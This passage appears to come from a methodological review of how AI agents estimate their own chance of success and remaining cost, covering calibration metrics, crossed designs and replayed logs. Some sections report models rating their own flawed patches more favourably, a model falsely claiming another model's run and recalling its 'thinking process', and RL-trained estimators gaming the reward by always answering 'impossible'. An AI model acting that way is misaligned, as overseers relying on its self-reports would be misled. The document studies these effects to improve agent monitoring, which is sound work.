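| Step depth and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, depth and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Training improved the confidence estimates in all three environments, but a regression on the step number and the length of the model's output did better in two of them. To test what the confidence added, Hathidara subtracted the part that these two quantities could predict. After this subtraction, the trained confidence still scored well above chance, while the untrained confidence scored between 0.479 and 0.534. Training therefore added information beyond position and length. That information could still be about task difficulty, because each game was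 run only once and no two runs of the same game can be compared.

Part of the gain came from answering in the right format. The untrained model often left out its confidence, and Hathidara counted each missing value as 0.5. On the steps where the model stated its confidence, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. These steps are a selected subset, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with 0.681 and 0.722, but they suggest that the untrained model's confidence was more informative than the table shows.

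The untrained model's average token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also predicted success in ALFWorld, with an AUROC of 0.741. That is better than the trained confidence, but computing the entropy requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Training the agent while it acts

For the live experiments, Hathidara had the agent make six attempts at each training task, which allowed all four comparisons. Hathidara then tested four versions of the calibration reward on 128 new ALFWorld tasks. A control agent had the same training without that reward.

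| Comparison | Steps | Step counter | Untrained agent | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All | 0.817 | 0.740 | 0.742 to 0.799 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.499 | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | First three | – | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within a task | All | 0.750 | 0.651 | 0.612 to 0.686 |
| Within a task | First three | – | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Same task and step | All | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

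The step counter's scores come from the untrained agent's runs. Across all steps, the counter scores better than the stated confidence even among attempts at the same task, because successful attempts end early and failed ones continue.

The pooled scores for the first three steps rose significantly with all four rewards. This gain came from ranking tasks better, as between-task scores rose with every reward, although only one increase, of 0.072, was statistically significant. On tasks where both the untrained and the trained agent had mixed outcomes, within-task scores for the first three steps were slightly but not significantly lower after training. The untrained agent's same-step score of 0.633 was already above chance, so it had some insight into its attempts, but training didn't change the same-step scores significantly.

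Training also let the agent rank tasks earlier. In a test that always took the model's most probable output, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. It could tell tasks apart only after the environment responded to its first action. Training raised the pooled AUROC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Ranking tasks this early could help decide which ones to attempt, but it doesn't help choose between two attempts at the same task.

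Results for individual attempts were more positive in TextWorld, where the within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step (95% interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps (0.010 to 0.130). The gain disappeared when measured over the whole run. These differences come from tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after training.

However, the absolute scores over the first three steps were all close to chance. The within-task AUROC was 0.476 before training and 0.506 afterwards, and a control agent without the calibration reward reached 0.517. Hathidara also couldn't separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of stating a confidence more consistently. The TextWorld result is therefore weak evidence that agents can learn to judge an attempt early on.

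### How learning the base rate lowers ECE

About 20% of the untrained agent's ALFWorld runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs. If every failed run lasted the maximum of 30 steps, the successful runs would have averaged about seven steps.

The untrained agent's mean confidence over all steps was 0.475, which was 0.418 above the share of successful steps (0.057). Its ECE was 0.419, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence on average. Training with one of the four rewards reduced mean confidence by 0.314 and ECE by 0.304. Across all four rewards, ECE fell to between 0.053 and 0.115. An estimator that assigned a confidence of 0.057 to every step would have an ECE of about zero, lower than that of any trained agent.

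Similarly, the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always estimating the base rate of 5.7% would score $0.057\times0.943=0.054$. Learning the base rate would therefore be enough to produce about 95% of the largest improvement. In the first three steps, where the base rate is 20.1%, a constant estimate would score 0.161. The trained agents did somewhat better, scoring 0.137 to 0.157.

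Long runs have a large influence on these scores because each of their steps counts. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a score that gives every run a total weight of 1. By default, step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps gets the weight

$$w_t=\frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}$$

so early steps count more than late ones. Their proof that honest estimates get the best expected score requires weights that are fixed in advance. These weights depend on the final length, which the agent doesn't know and which is often related to the outcome.

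Suppose 20% of runs succeed after seven steps and 80% fail after 30. The honest estimate at the first step is 20%. But that step has a weight of 0.25 in a successful run and only 0.065 in a failed one, so the estimate with the best expected score is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.25}{0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.065}\approx0.49$$

Drawing one random prefix from each run has a similar effect, because a given early step is more likely to be drawn from a short run than from a long one. Scoring at fixed steps, such as steps 1, 5 and 10, avoids the problem because every run that reaches a given step counts equally there, whatever its final length.

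### Confidence intervals for repeated measurements

All the prefixes of a run share one outcome, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs. BAGEN's Warehouse environment has 1,280 prefixes per model from 128 runs. If a model gave the same feasibility answer at every turn of a run, all ten answers would be correct or all ten would be wrong. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would then be 4.4 percentage points, but treating the prefixes as independent gives 1.4.

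Answers usually change during a run, so the real loss of information is smaller. With $m$ prefixes per run and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

At $\rho=0.5$, the 1,280 Warehouse prefixes would be worth about 233 independent ones.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of $\rho$. It draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs and prefixes of each task drawn, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Resampling runs gives the same result if every task has one run, but resampling tasks is safer when tasks have several, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

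Hathidara resampled tasks in the live experiments but individual steps in the offline ones, and notes that the offline intervals are therefore too narrow. The WebShop score of 0.850 has an interval of 0.773 to 0.910 and is based on only 18 to 23 successes. These successes appear to be individual steps, so the number of successful runs may be smaller. The live within-task changes in ALFWorld have properly calculated intervals but are based on just 7 to 13 tasks for each reward, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

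Some of BAGEN's samples are also far smaller than the 2,000 to 3,000 estimates per model and task that its main text reports. Claude Opus 4.7's 128 short search runs should yield only about 100 estimates, and the early-stopping table from Lin and colleagues lists 87. The counts in that table range from 85 to 1,280 across all pairs of model and environment.

The smaller counts make comparisons between models less certain. On the search task, 36.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's intervals contained the true cost, compared with 23.1% for Opus. If successful runs supplied prefixes in proportion to their number, these rates are based on about 73 and 66 estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then run from about −2 to 28 percentage points, even before accounting for the dependence between prefixes from the same run. Sonnet may well be the better estimator on this task, but there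 isn't enough data to establish that.

### Late steps come only from long runs

In the four-run example, only the failed run continues past step 3. An estimator that kept its confidence at 60% throughout could look well calibrated early on and badly overconfident from step 4. A curve of scores by step number therefore reflects changes in the set of runs as well as changes in the estimates.

The trained predictors tested by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on the Llama coding runs show how quickly the set can shrink:

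| After turn | Runs included | Model-task pairs with both outcomes | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 926 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 920 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 885 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 620 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

More than half of the runs had ended before turn 20. To check whether the predictions improved within the same set of runs, the researchers followed only the 63,657 that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC in this group rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out did not cause the early improvement. There is no similar check for the further rise by turn 20. The result also may not apply to the roughly 16,000 shorter runs left out of this group.

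Evidence from later turns didn't improve prediction for every agent. On 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20.

Comparing runs at the same fraction of their length keeps all of them in the sample, but it lets step position affect the scores again. At the halfway point of the four invented runs, the failed run is at step 5 and the others are at step 1 or 2. A predictor given only the step number, and not the fraction of the run completed, would then separate success from failure perfectly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of a published failure predictor. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of history. The final length of the run alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

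Step limits strengthen the link between length and failure, because a run that reaches the limit usually counts as failed, even if the agent would have succeeded with more steps. Raghu and colleagues score these runs with the probability that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued, which is a prefix value without the limit. When they have no estimate of that probability, they set it to zero, so the run counts as a failure.

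## Separating the quality of estimates from task performance

Lin and colleagues argue that estimating what a task will take is a different ability from doing it, so the best coder may not give the best estimates when used to monitor coding agents. Some of their data fit this view, but the data can't settle the question because each model estimated only its own runs.

### Separate roles and separate scores

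BAGEN separates task performance and estimation into two roles. The estimator works from the log of a finished run, so a bad estimate can't lower the success rate, and the agent can't make an estimate come true by giving up.

The protocol also scores estimates separately from task performance, so an agent that fails nine puzzles in ten can still get a perfect feasibility score if its estimator correctly identifies which puzzles it fails.

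The success rate still affects the estimate scores, however. If a share $p$ of the prefixes is feasible, an estimator that answers "feasible" every time gets

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 75.8% of the search questions correctly, and Qwen3-235B answered 35.2%. If the prefixes split in the same proportions, this constant answer would score 43% on Opus's runs and 26% on Qwen's. Success rates and feasibility scores would therefore rise together even if every estimator always gave this answer. In Sokoban, where Qwen solved 7.0% of its puzzles, the formula gives 6.5%, and Qwen's actual score after the first turn was 6.3%.

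Interval scores have a different problem because they come only from successful runs. A weak agent succeeds mostly on easy tasks, while a strong agent also succeeds on harder ones, where resource use may be less predictable. This could make the strong agent look like a worse estimator than it is.

### Recalculating the correlation

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 for each of three relations: success rate with interval hit rate, success rate with feasibility score, and hit rate with feasibility score. They cite 20 pairs of model and environment for the correlation between success rate and feasibility score, but Warehouse has no success rate, so only 15 pairs have one. The correlations below were recalculated from their results table and don't appear in the paper.

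| Relation | Pairs | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate and hit rate | 15 | 0.44 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Success rate and feasibility macro-F1 | 15 | 0.45 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Hit rate and feasibility macro-F1 | 20 | 0.33 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The published 0.35 is closest to the last row, which compares two kinds of estimate and doesn't involve task performance at all.

A correlation of 0.44 between success and hit rate could reflect no relation or a strong one. The interval around it is already wide and should be wider, because it treats the 15 pairs as independent when they come from only five models. Noise in the hit rates, some of which are based on very few runs, also pulls the correlation towards zero, so the data don't show that the relation is weak.

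The result also depends heavily on one model, Qwen, which had the lowest success rate in all three environments and the lowest or second-lowest hit rate. Without Qwen, the correlation drops to −0.06.

Mixing environments, by contrast, hides some of the correlation between success rate and hit rate among models facing the same tasks, because Sokoban had the lowest average success rate but the highest average hit rate. Subtracting each environment's averages raises the correlation to 0.72, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Without Qwen, it falls to 0.27, with an interval of about −0.4 to 0.8. The table thus shows that the weakest agent was also a poor estimator, but it doesn't establish whether more successful agents were better estimators among the other four.

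### When the best agent isn't the best estimator

A few clear reversals, where the model that performs better gives worse estimates, would be stronger evidence than a low correlation that estimate quality is separate from task performance. The most striking reversal is on SWE-bench. Opus repaired the most faults (71.9%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best feasibility score and GPT-5.2 had the best hit rate. GPT-5.2 repaired only 57.8% of the faults, yet its hit rate was 44.3%, compared with 30.3% for Opus. These hit rates come from 37 successful runs by GPT-5.2 and 46 by Opus, so the 14-point gap could still be chance if intervals from the same run tend to be right or wrong together.

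On the search questions, Opus had the highest success rate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest hit rate, but that difference could also be noise. In Sokoban, Opus came first on both measures, while Gemini had the best feasibility score but the lowest hit rate. Recognising that a puzzle is infeasible therefore seems to be a different skill from predicting how many tokens a solution will take.

King and colleagues tested all their estimators on the same finished runs, which makes the comparison fairer. When asked directly, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked those runs better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three benchmarks. Barkan and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between general ability and discrimination outside the Claude models. Given these results and the reversals in BAGEN, it is unwise to choose an estimator by its task success rate alone.

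### Giving every estimator the same runs

When each model estimates only its own runs, the estimation tasks differ between models. On the search questions, Opus averaged 1.78 turns and Qwen 9.94, so Opus usually had only one last answer left to estimate, while Qwen often had several searches left. On SWE-bench, Opus averaged 12 turns and Qwen 63, and each model had its own token budget.

One solution is to have all models read the same fixed set of trajectories. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) uses shared trajectories to compare the behavior of 100 models. It calculates how likely each model would be to take the recorded actions, which requires no new runs. Researchers could ask every model about success and cost at the same points in such a set. But if all the runs came from one agent, only that agent would be estimating its own work, and a model that behaves similarly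 might have an advantage.

A crossed design avoids this by having every model estimate every model's runs. Suppose two models produce these invented AUROC values:

| | Runs by A | Runs by B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates by A | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Estimates by B | 0.66 | 0.60 |

If each model judged only its own runs, A would lead by 0.10. On identical runs, it leads by just 0.04 and 0.02, so most of its apparent lead comes from having runs that are easier to judge. The table also shows whether the models judge their own runs better than each other's. With $S_{ij}$ as the score of estimator $i$ on runs by agent $j$, the average self-advantage is

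$$\frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2}-\frac{S_{AB}+S_{BA}}{2}=0.65-0.64=0.01$$

For BAGEN's five models, this design would require 25 sets of estimates per environment instead of five, but no new agent runs, because the logs already exist. The prompt would have to name the agent that produced the run, since "can you still finish?" and "can this agent still finish?" may have different answers.

### Judging one's own patches and another model's

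Kaddour and colleagues ran a small crossed experiment to check whether their assessors were overconfident because they favoured their own model's work. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each assessed 25 finished patches by each model. Their mean estimates of success were:

| Assessor | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. The paper concludes that GPT preferred its own patches while Gemini preferred GPT's, but the crossed table suggests a simpler explanation, that GPT's patches were better. GPT did solve more of the full set of 100 tasks (35% against 22%). Gemini also gave both sets of patches higher ratings than GPT did. On average, the models rated their own patches at 0.73 and each other's at 0.71, a difference of 2 points, so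 there is little sign that either favoured its own work. This supports the paper's broader conclusion that self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence.

The models were also not clearly better than each other at telling their own good patches from their bad ones. Both had an AUROC of 0.55 on GPT's patches. On Gemini's patches, Gemini scored 0.57 and GPT 0.39, but this gap is weak evidence because, with 25 patches and few successes, each value has a standard error of about 0.13 or more.

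### Self-knowledge or good reading

A model that predicts its own success from a log may be using only what any competent reader could find there, such as a failed test or a long series of repeated commands. A stronger claim is that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of the same log lacks. Researchers usually test this by giving a second model the same evidence and checking whether the first model predicts its own success more accurately than the second does.

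Several studies find such an advantage when models predict what they will say or do. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models without special training to predict things such as a particular word of their next answer or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. The models had to reply without reasoning first, so they couldn't work out the answer in advance. They generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it ($p=0.021$). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related finding that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than a different model's explanations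 did, even when the different model was stronger.

A model doesn't always predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. After training, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Predicting what a model will output is different from predicting whether that output will be correct. For example, a model might predict exactly which repair it will attempt but not whether the repair will pass the hidden tests.

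### Predicting one's own correctness

The evidence of privileged access is weaker for correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each of them would answer correctly. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, including Llama's own. Qwen also scored higher on the exam, with 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%. Judging finished work therefore seems to depend partly on being able to do the work.

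With the answers hidden, the two predictors were about equally accurate, at 77.6% and 78.2% in one comparison. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence against self-knowledge. But always predicting that Llama was right would also have scored about 78%, so equal accuracy can't show that the two predictors were equally good at telling Llama's right answers from its wrong ones, which AUROC would test better.

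They also trained Qwen3-8B on the answers of eight models. It then ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own untrained judgement. This shows that past records are useful, but it doesn't rule out privileged access, because only Qwen received this training.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why an ordinary test can miss a model's self-knowledge. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read the activations of the model being predicted, and others read a different model's activations. Across all questions, probes that read the model's own activations predicted little or no better than the others. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of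 maths questions, so a probe that detects whether the other model will succeed can also predict the original model's success most of the time.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, probes reading the model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by around 5%. On maths questions, they still had no advantage. A model may have private evidence about whether it remembers a fact, but this would be less help in predicting whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer.

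This test probably overstates the advantage. When exactly one model is right, any sign that one model will succeed is also a sign that the other will fail, so the signals the outside probe has learned can lead it to the wrong prediction.

An experiment in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests whether models act on such evidence. A model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and a score of 1 means it keeps exactly the questions it can answer. Most models scored above zero, but none above 0.32. Part of these scores may come from cues such as question length, which an outside observer could also use.

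None of these tests involves an agent partway through a task. A direct test for agents would use a crossed design, in which two agents each predict the outcomes of their own and each other's unfinished runs. It would score separately the tasks where the two agents' outcomes differ. Agents in the same environment often fail on the same hard tasks, so scores over all tasks could hide an agent's advantage in predicting its own outcomes here too.

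### Predictors trained on agents' runs

A predictor separate from the agent can show how much information a run contains beyond the agent's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues built one called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 statistics from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, then uses a simple regression to predict success. The statistics describe, for example, how confidence changes between steps and how uncertain the model was at the start and end. The tasks are mostly questions that the agent answers using tools. HLE, the hardest of the three sets below, contains expert exam questions.

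| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, trained predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On HLE, ECE fell almost to zero while AUROC barely rose, so the predictor probably learned mainly how rarely the agent succeeds. The gains in AUROC on the other two sets are better evidence that the token probabilities contain information missing from the stated confidence. The predictor is separate from the agent but uses the agent's token probabilities, which a person or model reading only the text of the log wouldn't have.

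In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small coding models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of their two methods had a higher AUROC than Holistic Trajectory Calibration. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on database tasks, their method scored 0.842 and Holistic Trajectory Calibration scored 0.743. They didn't compare these probes with probes trained on another model's activations on the same log, so the activations could reflect the difficulty of the task, which another model might represent just as well.

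Trained predictors often lose their calibration on new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained their predictor on a set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, it ranked the runs as well as one trained on HLE (0.645 against 0.644), but its ECE was 0.504 against 0.031. A predictor trained on seven datasets did better. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks left out of its training, it had a lower ECE than one trained directly on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

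Moving a predictor to a new agent can cause errors too. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied pairs of predictors using 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. In each pair, one predicts success and the other predicts failure, and the system stops a run when either reaches 95% confidence. Cao trained each pair on runs from nine agents and tested it on runs from the tenth.

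Most of the resulting decisions were correct, but two errors persisted:

- For GPT-5 mini, the predictor of success had a mean confidence of about 97% when it stopped a run, but only 78% of those runs succeeded.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, the predictor of failure was too confident by about 11 percentage points.

Correcting for each agent's overall success rate reduced the errors but didn't remove them. To check that the errors didn't come from differences in training, Cao also trained predictors on eight agents and tested each on the other two. Both errors kept their direction in every pairing with enough data, while most agents differed only slightly from one another. Neither error met the criteria for replication on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where the success predictor's confidence never reached the level needed to stop a GPT-5 mini run.

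An outside predictor's probabilities therefore need to be checked on each new agent before anyone relies on them. King and colleagues add that labelled runs are expensive to collect and go out of date as models and tools change. An agent can produce its own estimates without these runs, but those estimates need the same check.

### What training changed in BAGEN

Lin and colleagues also trained a model to make better estimates. Because the runs were already logged, any improvement had to come from better estimates rather than better play. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 794 labelled prefixes from one-box Sokoban puzzles, and in some cases then applied reinforcement learning. The test set had 380 prefixes, half of them feasible.

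Fine-tuning raised feasibility accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format. The initial accuracy does suggest a format problem, since always giving the same valid answer would have scored 50%. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly identified 46.3% of the feasible cases and 4.7% of the impossible ones. If all its answers had been valid, it would have called 53.7% of the feasible cases impossible but only 4.7% of the impossible ones. That pattern would be odd, so it is more likely that many answers were malformed and scored as errors.

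The rest of the gain may not reflect an ability the model had before training. The model was trained on hundreds of correct labels, and its prompts listed the tokens used at each turn, so it could have learned a simple rule, such as predicting that long runs will fail. Restricting the untrained model to valid answers would show how accurate its estimates already were.

Predicting the remaining cost was harder. The table gives results after five passes through the training data. Coverage is the hit rate on the feasible cases.

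| Training | Coverage | Median error of the interval's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 66% |
| Intervals of ±10% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Intervals of ±30% | 37.4% | 54% |
| Intervals of ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 28% |
| Intervals of ±1,000 tokens | 89.5% | 170% |

The last row shows that wider intervals can raise coverage far above the 47% at which the paper describes it as "capping", but such intervals are of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. Reaching 46.8% coverage with a 28% midpoint error is a real improvement, but reinforcement learning didn't always help. When it followed fine-tuning on intervals of ±100 tokens, it reduced coverage from 52.6% to 13.2%.

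The model may also have learned the wrong lesson about uncertainty from its training examples. Each target interval was centred on the true answer and had a width set in advance, so the model never saw an uncertain situation given a wider interval than a clear one.

Two versions of the model that were trained with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning beforehand, learned to answer "impossible" every time. This earned an average reward of 0.100, because half the cases were impossible and each correct "impossible" was worth 0.2. Ten of the 18 fine-tuned versions earned less than that, even though most of them judged feasibility correctly about 90% of the time. So the reward is a poor guide to which estimator is more useful.

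In other settings, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.7% coverage after training on the search task and 78.5% after training on Warehouse costs. Its feasibility accuracy in Warehouse was 84.6%, but some of that could come from the telltale time budgets in the feasible cases. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.8% accuracy in Sokoban with no correct intervals. If the same reward formula applied, its reward of 0.155 means that 77.5% of its answers were correct "impossible" answers, so it may have learned little more than to say "impossible".

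The trained estimators transferred poorly between tasks. Those moved between Sokoban and the search task kept 17% to 36% of their original reward, and their coverage on the new task was 10.5% in one case and zero in the other two. The coverage figures are the clearer evidence that cost estimation didn't transfer, because the reward percentages compare two tasks on which even a constant answer can earn different rewards.

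## Whether a replayed log shows what the running agent would have said

A language model has no memory of a run beyond what it receives as input. At each step, the agent's software sends the model a request containing its instructions, the history so far and a list of tools. If a researcher later sends the same request to the same model with a question added, the model is as likely to give any particular answer as it would have been if asked during the run. A replayed estimate is therefore as good as a live one if the request is identical, but ordinary logs often lack the information needed to reconstruct the request.

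### How a replayed request can differ

| Difference | Likely effect on the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning is missing | Too confident if the agent had private doubts, too low a cost if it had planned more work | Replay with and without the reasoning, using a model that exposes it |
| The history is longer or shorter | Extra early failures lower confidence, missing ones raise it | Save the exact request and compare it with the rebuilt one |
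| The system prompt is different | The role of an outside judge probably lowers confidence | Change only the system prompt |
| The sampling settings are different | Less randomness hides how much the answers vary | Draw several answers at the agent's own settings |
| The prompt adds a usage summary | Better cost estimates, and more warnings near the limit | Remove the summary |
| The question has a new wording | Depends on the wording | Ask several versions at the same prefix |

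Reasoning missing from the log matters only if the live agent still had it in context. Some providers remove earlier reasoning from the history during the run, and in those cases a replay without it loses nothing. The token counts in BAGEN's Sokoban training data include hidden reasoning that the saved text may omit. If a turn is recorded as using 600 tokens but has only 50 tokens of saved text, an estimator could use the gap as a sign that the puzzle was hard.

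In Sokoban, the replayed history may also differ from the one the agent had. The agent's software cut the dialogue to 2,500 tokens, but Lin and colleagues don't say whether they cut the replayed history in the same way. In a long run, the estimator's input may therefore include early failed attempts that were no longer in the agent's input.

The usage summary probably makes the largest difference to estimates of token use. An agent normally isn't given the token count for each of its past turns, but BAGEN's estimator is. BAGEN's results therefore show how well a model estimates token use when it can see these counts, and an agent without them would probably do worse. The counts could also lead the estimator to predict that later turns will use as many tokens as earlier ones, which would make its estimates too low if the difficult work is still ahead.

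BAGEN lists the same sampling settings for acting and estimating, so the settings shouldn't cause a mismatch. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, was zero for Gemini and Qwen. A model that would answer "impossible" 40% of the time at a higher temperature may give an interval every time at zero. Drawing ten answers per prefix at the higher temperature would reveal that uncertainty. Researchers also need to confirm that the provider hasn't updated the model since the run.

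### Who "you" refers to in BAGEN's prompts

BAGEN's prompts describe the run from different points of view:

| Environment | Who has completed the turns so far | Who or what may still finish |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | "you" | "you" |
| Search-R1 | "you" | "the search agent" |
| SWE-bench | "the coding agent" | "the agent" |
| Warehouse | "you" | "the rollout" |

The Warehouse estimator also gets a system prompt that describes it as "an evaluation agent for historical warehouse-management rollouts". In the Sokoban training data, the estimator keeps the player's system prompt.

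When a model judges its own run, all these questions have the same correct answer, but their wording may affect what information the model uses. "Can you finish?" directs it to its own strengths and weaknesses, while "Can the search agent finish?" could lead it to answer for a typical agent. The five models answered 61% of the search questions correctly on average, so "feasible" is a reasonable answer for a typical agent. Qwen3-235B answered only 35% correctly, so the same answer would usually be wrong for Qwen. The third-person wording could therefore make a weak model look more overconfident than the second-person wording would.

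The Sokoban wording would also cause errors if one model judged another's run, because "you" would then refer to the wrong agent.

The prompts measure related but different abilities, and BAGEN can't show how much the difference matters because it uses only one wording per environment. Differences between Sokoban and Warehouse scores could come from the tasks, the prompts or both. Using all four points of view in all four environments would require twelve more sets of estimates per model, but no new agent runs.

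### Judging the same work as author or outsider

The position of a piece of work in the conversation can matter more than a statement of who produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code patches and other actions in different formats. In one test, GPT-5 rated how likely its own patches for SWE-bench faults were to be correct:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC of the ratings |
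|---|---|
| In a user message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In an earlier turn of the model's own | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

GPT-5's AUROC fell because its ratings rose more for its incorrect patches than for its correct ones when they were presented as its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the model produced the patches, not just on the format.

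Explicit authorship labels had little effect. When a prompt presented an insecure patch in a user message and attributed it to the model itself, another model or no one in particular, the model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across the three versions.

The middle row of the table is a replay, because the researchers recorded a patch and inserted it into a new conversation as the model's own turn. Much of the bias remained, which is encouraging for BAGEN's method of replaying a run as dialogue history. It also suggests that phrases such as "the search agent" may have little effect if the model's turns still appear as its own. The Warehouse system prompt could have a larger effect than Khullar and colleagues' authorship labels because it gives the model a new role, which the labels didn't do.

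The assessors in the study by Kaddour and colleagues read finished patches as outside reviewers. If the same bias applies, the agents that wrote those patches would have been even more confident in the ones that failed, so the published overconfidence after a run would understate the agents' own.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. An AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found with their standard prompt, so GPT-5's good and bad patches were probably unusually easy to tell apart. Khullar and colleagues also tested patches written in a single response rather than in long agent runs. It is also unclear whether the last row represents live questioning. The methods section describes the patch and rating as one uninterrupted response, but according to the limitations section, the patches came from a model that had not been asked for a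 rating.

### Whether models notice inserted turns

In a crossed design, where models judge each other's runs, a model may read another agent's actions as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference. Six models each attempted 50 SWE-bench tasks. The researchers reloaded the runs from their logs and asked each model whether it had produced the earlier turns.

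Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model correctly labels its own runs as its own and how often it correctly labels other models' runs as not its own. Random guessing would score about 50%. For Claude models, the researchers left out runs by other Claude models because their style might have been nearly identical.

| Model | Standard question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning before the answer | Insertion explained in detail |
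|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 51% | 49% | 48% |

With so few runs, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 8 points. The Claude models could clearly recognise their own runs under some wordings, but the best wording varied by model. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first reduced its accuracy to near chance, while the same request helped Opus 4.6.

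Some correct answers had little to do with recognising a run's author. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency and disowned most of its own successful runs.

The software that reloaded the logs could also reveal which model wrote a turn. It added a hidden tag to some of GPT-5.2's turns, which appeared in the raw request but not in the log viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written a turn. Keeping the tags changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on ordinary chats. On 47 SWE-bench runs, the rate moved 8.5 points in the other direction, a difference of only four runs. Anyone who replays logs should therefore compare the raw requests, since the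 displayed text may look identical.

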